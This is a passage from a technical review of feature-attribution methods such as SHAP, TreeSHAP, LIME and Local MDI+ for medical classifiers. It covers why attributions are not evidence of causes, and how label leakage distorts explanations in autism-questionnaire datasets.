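| Referral decision at 20% | 0.08 | +0.56 | +0.40 | −0.04 | 1 |

The attribution for glucose is about twice as large as the one for obesity on the first two scales, but only 1.4 times as large for the decision. The attribution for the lack of a family history is about a third the size of obesity's on the probability scale and about a tenth for the decision. All three rows are correct, so if a paper reports "SHAP values" without naming the output, readers can't tell which output they explain.

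The Shapley values for the decision also include interactions between features, which the single numbers do not show separately. Knowing only that the patient is obese raises the expected referral from 0.08 to 0.195, a main effect of 0.11. Most of the rest of obesity's 0.40 comes from its interaction of 0.46 with glucose, which the Shapley value splits equally between the two features.

Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, recommend reporting main effects and interactions separately. In one of their examples, the expected output is 5 when neither feature is known, 10 when only the first is known, 3 when only the second is known and 12 when both are known. The second feature lowers the output by 2 on its own and raises it by 2 once the first is known. These effects cancel, so its Shapley value is zero.

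### TreeSHAP

If a forest's score is the average of its trees' scores, then by additivity its Shapley values are the averages of the trees' Shapley values. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, has two versions, both of which use the structure of each tree to avoid going through every combination of features.

The interventional version calculates marginal values using a background sample of real people. A larger sample makes the estimate more accurate but slows the calculation. Filom and colleagues report that the recommended size in the software's documentation is between 100 and 1,000 people, and that the original experiments used 200.

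The path-dependent version needs no background sample. At a question about a known feature, it follows the patient's branch. At a question about an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who took it. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) call this the most widely used version, although Filom and colleagues report that the interventional version is now the default in the main SHAP package.

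The path-dependent version can give different explanations for trees that make identical predictions. Suppose a clinic refers people only when two similar blood tests are both high. Each test is high in 20% of people, and both are high in 16%. One tree splits on test A first and another on test B first. For a patient with two high results, the values are as follows.

| Method | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
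| Path-dependent, tree that starts with A | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Path-dependent, tree that starts with B | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Marginal, either tree | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the tree that starts with A, people with a high A form a group in which 80% also have a high B, so the expected output when only A is known is 0.80. When only B is known, the algorithm follows both branches of the question about A. Only 20% of people take the branch that can lead to a referral, so the expected output is 0.20, even though 80% of people with a high B also have a high A. The two tests are equally useful, so a tree-growing algorithm would have to break a tie to choose between them, and that choice would determine which test appears six times as important as the other.

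Liu and colleagues proved that this inconsistency can occur when features are correlated, and that the path-dependent values may not approach the marginal ones even with unlimited data. Filom and colleagues give an example of two trees that have the same outputs and nearly the same impurity reductions, but different top-ranked features for a sizeable share of the data. Averaging over a forest may reduce the effect because its trees split first on different features, but the differences are not guaranteed to cancel.

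Rounding errors can also make TreeSHAP unstable on very deep trees. On one image data set, Wettenstein and colleagues found that its values no longer added up to the prediction beyond a depth of 32. Their replacement remained stable and was between 1.06 and 10.59 times faster on an ordinary processor across 12 test models. It still computes path-dependent values, so equivalent trees can still get different values. The team has added it to XGBoost, a program for boosted trees.

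### Averages, votes and small leaves

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard-voting forests, which classify by majority vote, from soft-voting ones, which average the trees' scores. It shows that marginal Shapley values are tractable for soft voting but intractable in general for hard voting.

A forest of three one-question trees shows why. One tree votes to refer people with high glucose, one people with obesity and one people with a family history. For the example patient, the share of votes is two-thirds, and its Shapley values are 0.27 for glucose, 0.24 for obesity and −0.07 for family history. Each comes from a single tree, divided by three. For the majority decision, the values are 0.51, 0.44 and −0.08. No tree can supply these separately, because whether one vote matters depends on the other two. (A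 forest that reports the share of votes as its score is still averaging. The difficulty starts when the output is the winning class, or a referral at a threshold.)

TreeSHAP values for an averaged score therefore do not exactly explain the decision to refer a patient, which may be what interests clinicians most. A sufficient reason from a SAT solver has a clearer meaning for that decision, although it too can be hard to compute.

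The values for averaged scores also depend on how many patients reached each leaf. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* that, for a fixed tree, each Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf scores. They then add a few imaginary patients of unknown disease status and calculate how far the values could move, an uncertainty that a single SHAP value does not show. In the running example, the leaf for high glucose and obesity without a family history has 45 people, of whom 18 are cases. Two additional patients could move its score from 40% to anywhere between 38% and 43%. In a leaf with one case and nobody else, which is common in fully grown trees, they could lower the score from 100% to 33%.

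### From one patient to a ranking

Studies often turn local values into a global ranking by averaging their absolute sizes over many patients. The signs have to go because, in naive Bayes, each feature's marginal values average exactly zero across the population. For a yes-or-no feature that occurs in a proportion p of people, the average absolute value works out as

mean |φ| = 2p(1 − p) × |weight when present − weight when absent|

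In the running example this gives 0.67 for glucose, 0.44 for obesity and 0.34 for family history. Obesity ranks above family history, although both have a likelihood ratio of 2, partly because obesity is more common.

A rare finding ranks low by average absolute Shapley value even if it is decisive for the few people who have it. The finding that occurs in 3 of 100 cases and no non-cases has a smoothed weight of 3.57, more than twice that of high glucose, but an average absolute Shapley value of only 0.02.

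SHAP rankings measure how far a feature moves the predictions, whereas permutation importance measures how much it helps accuracy. If a forest has learned chance patterns from a noise feature, that feature moves the predictions and can rank highly. Calculating SHAP values on new patients does not fix this, because the calculation does not use their diagnoses.

### LIME and Local MDI+

LIME, another popular method, creates many random variations of the patient's record, runs the classifier on each and fits a simple linear surrogate model to the results. The coefficients of that model are the explanation. Because the variations are random, a second run can give a different explanation. For the tree that starts with family history, the explanation would also depend on how often the variations changed two findings at once.

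LIME and SHAP often disagree with each other and with other methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Local MDI (mean decrease in impurity) uses the forest's structure more directly. It follows the patient's path through each tree and credits each feature with the impurity reductions at the splits that use it. It therefore has the same biases as impurity importance, and it can give credit to redundant conditions on the path.

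*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) adapts the MDI+ method to individual predictions. It fits the same kind of regression for each tree, using both the tree's training patients and its out-of-bag patients. It then multiplies the coefficients by the patient's values, adds up the results for each feature and averages them over the trees.

Liang and colleagues compared the method with LIME, TreeSHAP and Local MDI on 12 public data sets. For each person, they kept only the features that a method ranked highest and replaced the others with their averages. They then trained a new forest on the altered data and measured its performance on unaltered test data. The table gives each method's average rank, where 1 is best.

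| Method | Top 10% of features kept | Top 20% | Top 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local MDI+ | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| LIME | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| TreeSHAP | 2.83 | 2.83 | 3.08 |
| Local MDI | 3.75 | 3.83 | 3.50 |

Local MDI+ improved predictive performance by an average of 10%. The features it selected were also the most consistent across five forests trained with different random seeds. In simulations with 100 features, 50 of which were correlated with one another, the other three methods, but not Local MDI+, ranked independent noise features above the relevant ones when the correlation was very strong. Local MDI+ was faster than LIME but usually slower than TreeSHAP.

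The comparison measures how well methods find features that predict the outcome, not how faithfully they describe the forest. Its data sets also came mostly from outside medicine, including robot movements, house prices and spam. Like MDI+, the local version explains its own modified model. A clinic could reasonably use it to look for predictive features in its data. If a patient asks why the clinic's existing forest gave a score of 40%, marginal TreeSHAP values answer this more directly, because they add up to the difference between that score and the average.

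### Do Shapley values show which features matter?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. They count a feature as relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason for that decision. By this standard, an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value, and a relevant one can have a value of zero. Liang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that SHAP can produce misleading rankings.

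In the running example, the lack of a family history is irrelevant to the patient's referral but gets a small Shapley value of −0.04. This is consistent with the null-player axiom, which requires a value of zero only for a feature that never changes the expected output. Family history does change the tree's decision for other people. The Shapley value correctly measures how much each feature moved the expected output on average as the record was revealed, but not whether the decision would stand without the feature. Changing the value function does not reliably fix this, since family history got zero with one reference patient and −0.17 with another. A sufficient reason better explains which findings were enough for the referral.

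Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for sufficiently flexible models, using attributions to infer how a prediction would change if a feature changed may be no better than random guessing. People often use attributions this way. The paper gives the example of a clinical-trials study whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's result. The theorem covers SHAP and every other attribution method that is complete, meaning its values add up to the prediction's difference from the baseline, and linear, meaning that in a model without interactions each feature's value depends only on its own term.

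A Shapley value compares a patient with the population average and does not show how the predicted risk would change if the patient's reading changed. Suppose two models use only glucose to predict risk, and a third of people have low glucose, a third medium and a third high. One model gives these groups risks of 5%, 25% and 30%, and the other gives them 30%, 25% and 5%. The average risk is 20% in both, so a patient with medium glucose gets a Shapley value of +5 percentage points from either model. If the reading rose to high, the risk would rise to 30% in the first model and fall to 5% in the second.

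Two of the theorem's assumptions limit how it applies to the three classifiers. It assumes continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values. It also assumes a model flexible enough to combine almost any behaviour near the patient with almost any behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not. Naive Bayes with yes-or-no features is linear on the log-odds scale, so its Shapley values on that scale do show how the output would change if a feature changed. Obesity has a value of 0.80 when present and −0.30 when absent, so the log-odds would fall by exactly 1.10 if the clinic recorded the example patient as not obese.

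Bilodeau and colleagues found failures on average as well as in the worst case, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight data sets. The small tree's yes-or-no features fall outside the worst-case theorem, but the tree's value of −0.04 for family history would still mislead anyone who expected a different answer to change the referral.

Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. For the example patient, three runs are enough to find both contrastive explanations, glucose alone and obesity alone. With many features or continuous measurements, the number of possible changes grows quickly, so the clinic must first decide which changes it wants to know about.

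## Why an attribution is not evidence of a cause

Attributions describe how a model responds to its inputs, but people often read them as evidence about the effects of treatment. Changing a feature in a patient's record and rerunning the model shows how the score depends on that feature, but not what would happen if a treatment changed the same feature in the patient.

### Changing an input and changing a patient

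A model that uses only the glucose result from the running example gives a risk of 31% to people with high glucose and 5% to everyone else. If the 195 people with high glucose had instead spent years taking a drug that kept their glucose normal, the model would give each of them a risk of 5%. If high glucose causes the condition and nothing else explains the association, that risk would be correct, and only about 10 of them would have the condition instead of 60. If the condition raises glucose, or a third factor causes both, 60 of them would still have it, about six times as many as the model predicted.

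Causal notation distinguishes these ideas. P(condition | normal glucose) is the share of people with the condition among those who have normal glucose. P(condition | do(normal glucose)) is the share who would have it if a treatment gave everyone normal glucose. In the running example, the first is 5%, whatever explains the association. The second is 5% if high glucose is the cause, but 10%, the ordinary prevalence, if it is not. A classifier learns only the first kind of probability from its training data.

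Marginal Shapley values are also called "interventional", which can add to the confusion because the intervention is only on the model's inputs. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attributions from the effects of an external intervention on a feature. They write that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) gives the example of a tool that assesses people's risk of long-term unemployment. An explanation might show that being 56 or older contributed to a high score. This feature did cause the algorithm to produce the score, but a reader could easily conclude that being 56 or older causes long-term unemployment.

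A model in *A Factored Generalized Additive Model for Clinical Decision Support* (2019) predicts a higher risk of acute kidney injury in surgical patients when their maximum heart rate rises from 100 to 110 beats per minute. The paper points out that an underlying problem, not the fast heart rate, increases the risk. Yet it also suggests that low doses of phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, might reduce the risk if all other features stayed constant. A researcher can hold the other features constant in the model's input, but giving a patient phenylephrine changes several of them.

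### A simulation with known causes

Carriero and colleagues tested SHAP in a simulation where they already knew the causes. They trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients with suspected kidney disease, using smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescriptions as features. On another 100,000 simulated patients, the model was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.80, but its SHAP values represented the causes poorly.

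| Feature | True effect on kidney disease | SHAP result |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Raises the risk by causing hypertension | Ranked last |
| Age | Older age raises the risk | Older age lowers the predicted risk |
| Insulin prescription | None | Ranked first |

The study does not give simple percentages for these relationships, so the next three paragraphs use invented numbers to show how each result can arise.

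Hypertension is a mediator, a variable on the causal path from smoking to kidney disease. Suppose half of smokers and a quarter of non-smokers have hypertension, and kidney disease affects 20% of people with hypertension and 8% of people without it. Smoking then raises the risk from 11% to 14%. But among people with the same hypertension status, smokers and non-smokers have the same risk, so smoking adds nothing to a prediction that already uses hypertension. Smoking's low attribution rank does not mean that it is harmless.

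Hospital admission is a collider, a variable caused by two others, here age and kidney disease. Suppose kidney disease affects 10% of younger people and 20% of older people, and half of those affected are in hospital whatever their age. Among people without kidney disease, 5% of the younger and 30% of the older are in hospital for other reasons. In hospital, 53% of younger patients then have kidney disease, compared with 29% of older patients. Selecting only hospital patients has reversed the association between age and kidney disease. This pattern would help a model predict kidney disease in a similar hospital, but in a screening programme for the general public it would lead the model to underestimate older people's risk relative to younger people's.

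Diabetes is a confounder because it causes both the insulin prescription and the kidney disease. Suppose 10% of patients have diabetes, half of them take insulin, and kidney disease affects 40% of patients with diabetes and 10% of patients without it. Kidney disease then affects 40% of insulin users but only 12% of patients not taking insulin, even though insulin has no effect on it. If the hospital had recorded diabetes, the model could have used that instead of insulin. Carriero and colleagues warn that telling patients to stop taking insulin would not prevent kidney disease and would probably make their health worse.

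The SHAP calculation was correct in each case. The results described real patterns in the development data, and those patterns depended on which variables the researchers recorded and which patients they included. The misleading patterns are easy to identify when there are only six variables and the causes are known. This is harder with a clinical model, which may have hundreds of features and involve causes that nobody fully knows.

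### Why the choice of classifier does not help

The same problem affects naive Bayes, single trees and random forests, because they also learn from how often features and diagnoses occur together. Carriero and colleagues extend their argument to models that are fully transparent by design. *Reflection on modern methods* notes that many machine-learning methods essentially perform regression, so they need the same care in distinguishing prediction from causation.

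The three classifiers could still give different attributions in the kidney example. Naive Bayes estimates each weight separately, so it would give smoking a positive weight of 0.13 if half of the patients smoked. Splitting on smoking would not improve a tree that had already split on hypertension. A forest might give smoking some importance, because hypertension would not be among the randomly chosen features at every split. Including smoking does not make naive Bayes a better guide to causes. It would also give insulin a weight of 1.50, more than high glucose has in the running example, although insulin has no effect.

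The arrows in the naive Bayes network are not evidence of causes either. They run from the disease to every feature, including family history, which the disease does not cause.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s a team led by Gregory Cooper compared models for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. One method, which learned rules from patient records, predicted a lower risk of death for people with asthma. The records were accurate, but hospitals had typically sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers chose a more transparent logistic regression to avoid the danger.

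In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution for each feature and, in their version, for some pairs of features. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) explains that if a hospital had used the model to decide which pneumonia patients to admit first, it could have given those with asthma lower priority and so withheld the treatment that had been keeping them alive.

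Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed this danger. When the test patients come from the same records as the training patients, they have received the same care, so a model that predicts low risk for people with asthma appears correct. In *GAM Changer* (2021), a random forest had an AUROC of 0.845 on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, and a generalised additive model had 0.853.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that surprising patterns like this one could help researchers find missing confounders, such as special treatment for people with asthma. Strictly speaking, the treatment was a mediator rather than a confounder, because doctors gave it in response to the asthma. Asthma may therefore have caused the lower death rate in these hospitals, through the care it led to. It would have been a mistake to assume that the risk would stay low if that care stopped.

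Researchers have proposed two ways to repair the model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding treatment as a feature, after which asthma would probably raise the predicted risk. However, a hospital does not yet know each patient's treatment when it decides whom to admit. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) shows how a developer can delete asthma's contribution, which gives people with asthma an average risk. The paper calls this a conservative edit, because their risk should arguably be higher than average. The edit removes an obvious danger, but it rests on clinical judgement and does not measure the effect of asthma.

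### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often list all the coefficients of a regression in their second table. In 2013 Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland coined the term "Table 2 fallacy" for the mistake of reading every coefficient in such a table as a causal effect.

Different causal questions require different comparisons. A researcher measuring the effect of hypertension on kidney disease may need to compare people with the same smoking habits. To measure the full effect of smoking, though, the researcher should not compare people with the same hypertension status, because smoking does its harm through hypertension. A single regression with both features cannot answer both questions. In the kidney example, its coefficient for smoking would be zero, even though smoking raises the risk from 11% to 14%. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (Romo, Barcellini and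 colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which adjusting for birth weight can hide part of the effect of a mother's smoking on infant deaths.

*Lost without a cause* describes a study of COVID-19 deaths among 17 million people that put all the possible risk factors into one regression. Current smokers appeared to have a lower risk than people who had never smoked. The researchers warned against interpreting the results causally, but readers, and at times the researchers themselves, did so anyway. Governments and health bodies then adopted policies based on such interpretations, which may have increased the risk to vulnerable people. Romo and colleagues add that the mistaken belief that smoking was protective led to unproductive research on nicotine and may have increased tobacco use.

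A chart of SHAP values encourages the same mistake because it shows every feature on one scale, so readers may interpret every bar as the same kind of causal effect. Carriero and colleagues point out that the assumptions needed for a causal estimate usually hold for at most one variable in a model, such as a treatment.

### How clinical papers word their findings

Many recent clinical papers state that SHAP values do not show causes. A reader should also check whether the paper's recommendations depend on a causal claim.

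| Recommendation | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Monitor people with high scores | The model predicts well in this population, and monitoring helps such people |
| Record the top-ranked features for everyone | The features improve predictions enough to justify collecting them |
| Change a top-ranked feature to lower the risk | Changing the feature improves the outcome |

*Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a July 2026 study of people taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes or weight loss, cautions that influential features may be markers of severe disease or complex treatment. It also suggests that the explanations may help guide "earlier monitoring or therapeutic optimization strategies", although it calls these uses exploratory. A good prediction can help clinicians decide whom to monitor, but choosing a better treatment requires evidence about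 what each treatment does.

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, predicted live births after fertility treatment. They distinguish interpretability from causality, and warn that a high SHAP value for embryo quality does not mean that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a birth. They also describe their explanations as "clinically actionable", which need not contradict this warning, since their main example is counselling a patient about her chances.

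Their embryo-quality feature combines the quality of the embryos with the number transferred. One high-quality embryo had an average SHAP value of +0.24 and two had +0.42. Women who receive two embryos may differ from women who receive one in ways that affect their chances, so this difference alone does not justify transferring two. The outcome also does not include the extra risks of a twin pregnancy.

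Other papers combine disclaimers with causal labels. Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, trained a random forest on data from patients with a brain haemorrhage. Their methods include a section called "SHAP and causal inference analysis", and one figure shows a "causal" graph, though they repeatedly state that the results do not establish causes. They based the graph on existing medical knowledge and did not use it to estimate the effect of any feature. They also changed imaging features in the records of borderline patients and found that the predicted risk changed greatly. This shows only that the forest uses those features, but they took it as support for the idea that variation within the haemorrhage carries independent information about prognosis.

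A feature's name can suggest a mechanism that nobody has measured. In *Interpretable machine learning identifies a clinically inferred inflammasome-associated inflammatory injury phenotype*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a random forest to distinguish severe from mild pneumonia in 82 children. One of the two leading features was their "Inflammasome-associated Inflammatory Injury Index", the average of five standardised measurements, including temperature and C-reactive protein. An inflammasome is a group of proteins that triggers inflammation, and the study measured none of these proteins. The researchers state this clearly, but someone who sees only the index's name in a SHAP chart might think the forest had detected inflammasome activity.

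*Explainable machine learning using pretreatment complete blood count parameters and demographic characteristics* (Qiao, Long and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful example. It compared models for deciding which patients should have an endoscopy to look for stomach cancer. The AUROC was 0.831 for a random forest, 0.816 for naive Bayes and 0.802 for a decision tree. Lymphocyte count, a measure of one type of white blood cell, ranked first among six features, and an XGBoost model ranked all six in the same order. This agreement makes the ranking look more reliable as a description of the data, but it adds no evidence about causes, because both models learned from the same patients. The study describes the blood results as a pattern associated with the disease, not as a causal mechanism. A low lymphocyte count could be useful for screening even if the cancer caused it.

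Careful vocabulary can help separate prediction from causation. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* recommends using "feature" for any model input and "predictor" only for one that researchers have shown to have predictive value, and it distinguishes both from "risk factor" and "causal factor". The term "risk factor" is especially ambiguous. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* found it in 59 of 66 analyses of such factors. Some of these analyses implied that the factors were causes by discussing them as targets for treatment. Some medical journals restrict explicit causal language in observational studies, so the causal claim may appear only in a paper's recommendations.

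### How common the mistake is

The closest count of mistaken claims based on SHAP comes from business research. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examined 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5% interpreted the explanations in problematic ways. The review looked for papers that used explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the data, a broader category than causal claims, so the percentage does not show how often clinical papers mistake attributions for causes.

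Reviews of medical research have counted causal interpretations more directly, though not only in papers that use SHAP. *Prediction or causality?* (Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields. Of the 47 studies that aimed to predict an outcome, 14 (30%) interpreted the predictors as causes. These studies often suggested changing a predictor to improve patients' prognosis. One, which presented a risk score for dementia, concluded that a high body mass index had some protective effects.

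Romo and colleagues found a higher rate in cohort studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis that included HIV status. Among 30 studies with a predictive question or method, 15 interpreted predictors causally and 19 proposed interventions to change them. The two reviews used related checklists, but one covered leading journals and the other a single narrow topic, so the difference does not show that the problem has become more common. In both, researchers made this mistake with ordinary statistical models, so replacing a table of coefficients with a SHAP chart is unlikely to prevent it.

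### When a causal reading is defensible

A causal claim needs evidence or assumptions that an attribution does not supply. The strongest evidence usually comes from a randomised trial, where chance decides who receives the treatment, so the treated and untreated groups should differ in their other characteristics only by chance.

When a trial is impossible, researchers can draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and use it to decide which variables to adjust for. If Z stands for all the confounders of a treatment and an outcome, then

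P(outcome | do(treatment)) = sum, over every value z of Z, of P(outcome | treatment, z) × P(z)

The formula takes the risk among treated people in each group z and weights it by that group's share of the whole population. Z must not include mediators, which would hide part of the effect, or colliders, which could create a false one. Every group must also contain both treated and untreated people. In the kidney example, nobody without diabetes takes insulin, so researchers could estimate its effect only among people with diabetes. Their risk is 40% with or without insulin, so the estimated effect is correctly zero.

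The calculation cannot prove that the graph is right. If researchers leave out an important confounder, the formula still gives an answer, but it may be wrong. The main steps of causal machine learning in *Decoding the genomic symphony* therefore include defining the exact causal quantity before choosing a model, checking the assumptions and testing how robust the results are. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* recommends causal methods for models meant to support treatment choices, such as target-trial emulation, in which researchers analyse existing records according to the design of a trial they would have liked to run.

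Developers can also build a model to predict outcomes under a particular treatment. For pneumonia, such a model would estimate each patient's risk of death without intensive care, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know when deciding whom to admit. Carriero and colleagues caution that a causal estimate for one treatment does not give the model's other features a causal meaning. They also note that methods for causal explanation assume a known causal graph, which is rarely available for clinical models with many features.

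Some researchers use SHAP to look for causes. *Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence* converts patient records into underlying patterns, then trains random forests and other models on them to predict whether a lung nodule is malignant. It treats the patterns with the largest SHAP values as inferred causes and compares the top 20 with a reference list. This comparison can show whether the method finds causes that experts already recognise, but it cannot confirm a newly proposed cause, which might instead be a consequence of the disease or of the tests doctors ordered.

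### What attributions can still contribute

An attribution can suggest a hypothesis for a trial or a causal study to test, and it can reveal errors. Qiao and colleagues suggest that clinicians could check whether a high cancer risk comes from the expected pattern of blood results or from one unusual value, which the laboratory could verify. They add that a plausible explanation does not guarantee a correct prediction.

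Researchers disagree about what to do when a feature seems medically implausible. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, state that SHAP is not evidence of causation, but they also propose a "causal plausibility assessment", which a model fails if its main explanations depend mostly on features without a plausible mechanism. Carriero and colleagues argue that explanations are a poor way to judge whether a model makes sense, because good prediction models can contain surprising associations. Their simulated model made accurate, well-calibrated predictions, but it might fail the proposed test because its top feature has no effect on kidney disease and its age pattern is the reverse of the true effect.

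A surprising attribution is therefore a better reason to investigate a model than to reject it. The developer can ask whether the pattern will hold among the people the clinic plans to assess, and whether acting on the scores would change that pattern. The age pattern in the simulation could be useful in a similar hospital but would fail in public screening. The asthma pattern was accurate only while doctors kept treating patients with asthma as high-risk.

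## When the explanation describes the label or the record instead of the disease

A classifier learns to predict the label in its training data, which is not always the disease itself. Researchers sometimes create the label by applying a rule to the same features that the classifier uses. This is a form of label leakage, which means using features that helped define the outcome or that follow from it. An attribution can then be accurate about the rule but give almost no information about the disease. Medical records cause a related problem because they partly reflect what doctors already suspected.

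### Questionnaires that supply both features and labels

Autism is a developmental condition that clinicians diagnose from a person's behaviour. Short questionnaires help them decide who needs a full assessment. Two of these, the Q-CHAT-10 for toddlers and the AQ-10 for older children and adults, have ten items worth one point each. Researchers often test classifiers on public data sets of answers to these questionnaires. The web page for one data set, *Autism Screening Adult* (Thabtah, 2017), lists the ten item scores as features for 704 people and offers the data for classification, but does not explain where the label came from.

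The label is a cut-off on the questionnaire score, not a clinician's diagnosis. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, added up each person's answers and compared the total with the label. Every toddler with at least 4 points had a positive label, and every other toddler had a negative one. The same rule held for all 704 adults, with a cut-off of 7. The researchers had been investigating a program that combined these questionnaires with brain scans and had a reported accuracy of 99.9%. Without the questionnaires, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 64%.

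In *Label leakage unmasked* (June 2026), Ben Ammar and Karamti audited a larger collection of 7,129 records, combining those of 1,054 toddlers with 6,075 AQ-10 records. The toddler label was again positive exactly when the score was above 3. For the AQ-10 they tested a cut-off of 6. Everyone with a positive label reached it, but so did 1,076 people with a negative label, so they called the rule approximate. A cut-off of 7 would explain this pattern if those 1,076 people all scored exactly 6. In the audit, models that had the score as a feature classified essentially everyone correctly, which also suggests that an exact rule exists.

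The audit trained each model on three sets of features, and the table gives the AUROC for predicting the questionnaire label. The demographic features were age, age group, sex, jaundice at birth and family history of autism. Gradient boosting did best without the questionnaire. The audit did not test naive Bayes.

| Features | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, ten items and demographics | 1.000 | 1.000 | About 1.000 |
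| Ten items and demographics | 0.946 | 0.937 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Demographics only | 0.766 | 0.748 | 0.761 |

If the score were always the sum of the items, the items alone should have done almost as well as the score. The gap suggests that some scores in the larger file do not match the recorded answers, though the audit does not check this.

Even 0.766 overstates what demographic features can predict. In an XGBoost model, shuffling age group lowered the AUROC by 0.194 and shuffling age by 0.153, compared with 0.012 for family history and 0.006 each for jaundice and sex. SHAP also ranked the two age features highest. But age identifies which questionnaire a person answered, and 69% of the toddlers had a positive label, compared with 30% of everyone else. Knowing only whether someone is a toddler gives an AUROC of 0.61.

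When Ben Ammar and Karamti removed both age features, the AUROC fell to 0.536, close to chance. It was 0.615 among toddlers alone and 0.733 in the AQ-10 group, which still mixes children, adolescents and adults. The XGBoost model's probabilities were well calibrated, so a calibration check would not have revealed the problem.

### Faithful explanations of a scoring rule

Suppose the clinic in the running example had no diagnoses and gave a positive label to everyone with at least two of the three findings. A classifier could learn this rule perfectly and reach an AUROC of 1 against these labels. Yet the rule gives a positive label to only 50 of every 100 people who have the condition and to 92 of every 900 who do not, so only 35% of positive labels are correct. The table compares the evidence each finding provides about the condition with its importance in the classifier.

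| Feature | Weight of evidence for the condition | Points in the labelling rule | Permutation importance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High glucose | 1.39 | 1 | 11.8 |
| Obesity | 0.69 | 1 | 12.7 |
| Family history | 0.69 | 1 | 11.9 |

High glucose is the strongest evidence for the condition but ranks last in importance, because the rule gives every finding one point. The small differences in importance come from how common the findings are and how often they occur together. A more faithful explanation method would not help, because the ranking correctly describes the classifier, which correctly describes the label.

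Local explanations of the toddler label also describe the arithmetic of the checklist. If a toddler has exactly four points, those four answers are the only sufficient reason for the positive label. If a toddler has eight points, any four of the eight are enough, so there are 70 sufficient reasons. When the reference is a toddler with no points, each positive answer has a Shapley value of 0.25 for the first child and 0.125 for the second, so the child with more signs of autism gets a smaller attribution for each sign.

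### Rankings of the AQ-10 items by age

In *ASD-Bench*, Singh, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) trained 17 models on 4,068 AQ-10 records, using only the ten items as features. They then averaged the models' importance scores in each age group.

| Age group | Records | Highest-ranked item | Average importance | Agreement among models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | 2,514 | A9, enjoying social chit-chat (a point for disagreeing) | 0.240 | 11 of 17 ranked it first |
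| 12–16 | 818 | A5, noticing patterns | 0.138 | 5 of 17 ranked it first |
| 17–64 | 736 | A5, closely followed by A9 | 0.722 | Eight different items ranked first |

The paper interprets these rankings as information about autism. It calls social motivation the primary marker in early childhood. It also suggests, only as a plausible hypothesis, that A9 matters less in adolescence because teenagers learn to mask social difficulties.

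For adults, the scoring rule is a simpler explanation. If every item adds one point towards a cut-off, the items should have similar importance, and they did. Ten of the 17 models, including logistic regression, classified all the adults in the test set correctly, which is easy when the label depends only on a sum. Singh and colleagues attribute the perfect results to the small sample and its limited diversity.

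The results for younger people are harder to interpret. The best AUROC was 0.963 for children and 0.900 for adolescents, so the models did not recover an exact rule. The labels may have come from a different process, or the records may contain errors. The item ranking could also change with age because some answers are more common at some ages than at others. Without independent diagnoses, we cannot tell which explanation is right. The abstract describes the findings as "proof-of-concept evidence on questionnaire-derived labels", not as a clinical test of how well the models diagnose autism, and that caution applies equally to the item rankings and the accuracy figures.

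### Shortening a diagnostic interview

Leakage is harder to notice when a paper calls its label a diagnosis. The Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised (ADI-R) consists of 93 questions that a trained professional asks a parent or carer, and it can take two and a half hours. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Shorten the Behavioral Diagnosis of Autism*, Wall, Dally and colleagues (2012) used the answers for 891 people with autism and 75 without it to look for a shorter version. The best of the 15 methods they tried was an alternating decision tree, which adds up points from several small sets of questions. It used seven questions and misclassified one of the 966 people.

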